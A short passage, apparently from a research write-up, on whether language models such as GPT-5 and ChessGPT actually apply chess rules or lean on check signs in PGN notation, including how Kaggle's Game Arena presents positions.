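A model that can use a rule doesn't always do so. In the random placements, GPT-5 could usually find a legal move when it reasoned but often didn't when it had to answer at once. Similarly, a model that can work out whether a move gives check might still rely on the plus sign when one is available.

Existing chess competitions can't settle this. In Kaggle's Game Arena (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), models receive the position in FEN and the full game in PGN. The PGN normally includes check signs, so a model could use either the signs or the position to find a legal reply to a check. The organizers accept moves written without a check sign, but this doesn't remove any signs from the input.

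General language models may depend on the sign less than ChessGPT does. Their training text probably includes games written down by people who leave the signs out, so a missing sign would be much less informative. Reasoning should also reduce this dependence, because the model can write out the position and look for attacks before it moves.
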